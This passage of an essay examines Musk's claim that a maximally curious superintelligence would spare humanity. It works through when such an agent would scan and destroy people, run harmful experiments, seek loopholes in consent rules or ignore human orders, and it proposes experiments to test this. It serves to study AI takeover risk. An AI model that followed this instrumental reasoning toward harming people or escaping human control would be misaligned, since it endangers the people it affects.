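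Some objections depend on what the designer means by curiosity. Alexander imagines an AI that empties the solar system to be sure it knows every fact about it. Mowshowitz points out that the easiest answer to "where will humanity go?" is "nowhere". These worries apply to an agent that seeks certainty, but one that seeks information gain would lose by destroying people it hadn't finished studying, because it could no longer learn how they would have behaved.

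### Reasoning it through for an information maximiser

KL-KSA, the ideal knowledge seeker, values only information gain. The reasoning here about what such an agent would do with people is informal, and the numbers are illustrative.

A fixed subject teaches less and less. Suppose the agent measures one unknown quantity again and again, and the error in each measurement is about as large as its initial uncertainty. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, its total information after n measurements is

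½ log₂(1 + n) bits

The first measurement brings 0.5 bits and the hundredth about 0.007.

People keep writing songs and starting wars, but whether the agent keeps learning from them depends on what it counts as knowledge. If it counts only general laws, then once it knows the odds of each kind of war, it learns nothing from another one. If it counts every particular fact, it can keep learning from people, but it can also learn from rocks. Specifying the exact state of the atoms in one gram of quartz at room temperature takes about 7 × 10²² bits, several hundred times as many as writing out the DNA of everyone alive. Musk needs a measure under which people are more interesting than quartz and the agent can always learn more from them. The agent's designer would have to find such a measure, if one exists, and then check that nothing scored higher than people.

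The agent would also compare what it could learn from people with what it could learn by using their matter and energy for telescopes and particle accelerators. More equipment brings more knowledge, so the agent has Bostrom's instrumental reason to acquire resources. Suppose living people yield 10 units of knowledge in the first year, beyond what the agent could learn from records of them, and the yield then falls. The table shows how long the agent would keep people alive before equipment became the better use of their resources.

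| How the yield from people falls | Equipment yields 2 units a year | Equipment yields 0.000001 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| By 10 per cent every year | 16 years | 153 years |
| To 10/n in year n | 5 years | 10 million years |

The right-hand column represents a machine that already has most of the sun's energy and would gain very little from Earth. Musk's argument is strongest there, particularly if the yield from people falls slowly. The left-hand column is closer to a young superintelligence whose only resources are on Earth. The equipment's yield would also fall as the agent came to understand the rest of nature, which would favour keeping people longer.

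The agent's time horizon also matters. If taking people apart would yield 50 units at once and watching them would yield 10, an agent with one year left would take them apart. An agent with centuries ahead could watch them first and dissect them later, so a long horizon delays the harm but doesn't prevent it.

A curious superintelligence would find people easier to replace if it had detailed records of them. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious one would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run mostly crude simulations. If it suspected that the scans had missed something, it would have good reason to keep some of the originals, but not necessarily all 8 billion. Pollsters, for example, need a random sample of only about 1,000 people to estimate an opinion to within roughly 3 percentage points. A cautious agent might keep a small population in a reserve,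 or just frozen embryos.

Uncertainty could also make the agent more dangerous. It might run harmful experiments because it couldn't predict the results, and an agent guaranteed to explore forever would eventually try nearly everything it could do to people.

Musk also argues from uncertainty. In a December 2026 interview covered by IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he suggested that digital intelligence might prove fragile and that resilient humans could serve as a safeguard. This is a sensible reason for a machine to keep people around, but it doesn't depend on curiosity, since a paperclip maximiser would have the same reason. It would also last only until the machine had a better backup.

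### Curiosity as one aim among several

Musk doesn't always rely on curiosity alone. ThePrint reports that he wants AI grounded in "truth, beauty, and curiosity". In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the December interview, he praises a proposal to make AI maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this isn't the whole plan.

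How much would the other aims have to count? Suppose an agent maximises

w × human welfare + (1 − w) × knowledge

where welfare is 1 if people flourish and 0 if they are gone. If destroying humanity would add D units of knowledge, the agent spares it when w is greater than D/(1 + D). For a machine that owns the solar system, D might be one millionth, and a weight of about one in a million would be enough. For a machine still confined to Earth, D might be 99, and the weight would have to exceed 0.99. No single weight is safe at every stage, unless the designer also caps how much knowledge can count.

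An agent that gives human welfare enough weight to prevent extinction may still commit atrocities. If it weights learning and welfare equally, and counts everyone's welfare equally, ruining one life in 8 billion lowers its score by less than a billionth. It would gain from any experiment that ruined one life but raised its score for learning by more than that. The freedom-of-action proposal has the same weakness if the agent adds up everyone's freedom, because it could imprison a few people to increase the total.

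Research ethics requires consent from human subjects, whatever the experiment might reveal. A designer could give an AI a similar rule and let curiosity choose only among the actions the rule allows. The rule would then protect people, while curiosity would add nothing to their safety and would give the agent a standing reason to look for loopholes.

All of these designs require developers to know which goal they have instilled, and Alexander argues that they can't. An AI rewarded for acting curious might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons, but several goals would fit this behaviour, and it could have learned any of them. It might, for instance, care only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would add complications. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that instilling maximal curiosity is about as hard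 as instilling good values, and wouldn't protect people even if it worked. If so, a developer who could do either should instil good values.

Musk objects that programming morality into an AI means choosing whose morality to use. That is a fair worry, but choosing curiosity also imposes one person's idea of what matters. Alexander adds that people could tell an AI that follows orders to try being curious, then tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people, whereas an AI built to be maximally curious would have no reason to obey.

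Patel raised a related doubt about truth-seeking, the other half of Musk's plan. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so a mind can be rigorous about nature and still serve terrible ends. Musk replied that scientists stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it doesn't show that being good at physics makes a mind care about people.

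### What would count as evidence

Existing experiments address only individual steps of the argument. Pathak and colleagues' agent earned almost no reward from corridors it could already predict, which supports the claim that interest fades. But corridors, unlike people, don't create new things such as songs, and the agent couldn't take them apart to see how they worked.

A closer test would put an agent rewarded only for information gain into a simulated world of simple creatures that it could watch, dissect, copy or replace. Researchers could vary how long the agent had, how much information it gave up by leaving the creatures alone, and how accurate the copies were. Musk's argument would look much stronger if the agent kept the creatures alive and undisturbed in most of these settings, while the pessimists would have some support if it did so only when the alternatives yielded almost no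 information.

Researchers could run another test with language models by training one of two copies to be inquisitive, then giving both a choice between a harmless experiment and a more informative one that hurts simulated subjects. Even if the inquisitive copy chose the harmful experiment no more often, this would be weak evidence about a mind that wanted only knowledge, because both copies would have absorbed a good deal of human ethics from their training text.

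Researchers could also begin to measure how fast people stop being informative. They could train models on successive years of records of human behaviour and check whether the improvement from each new year falls by a constant fraction or more slowly. In the example above, with Earth's resources worth almost nothing to the machine, a constant fractional decline gave 153 years and a slower decline gave 10 million.
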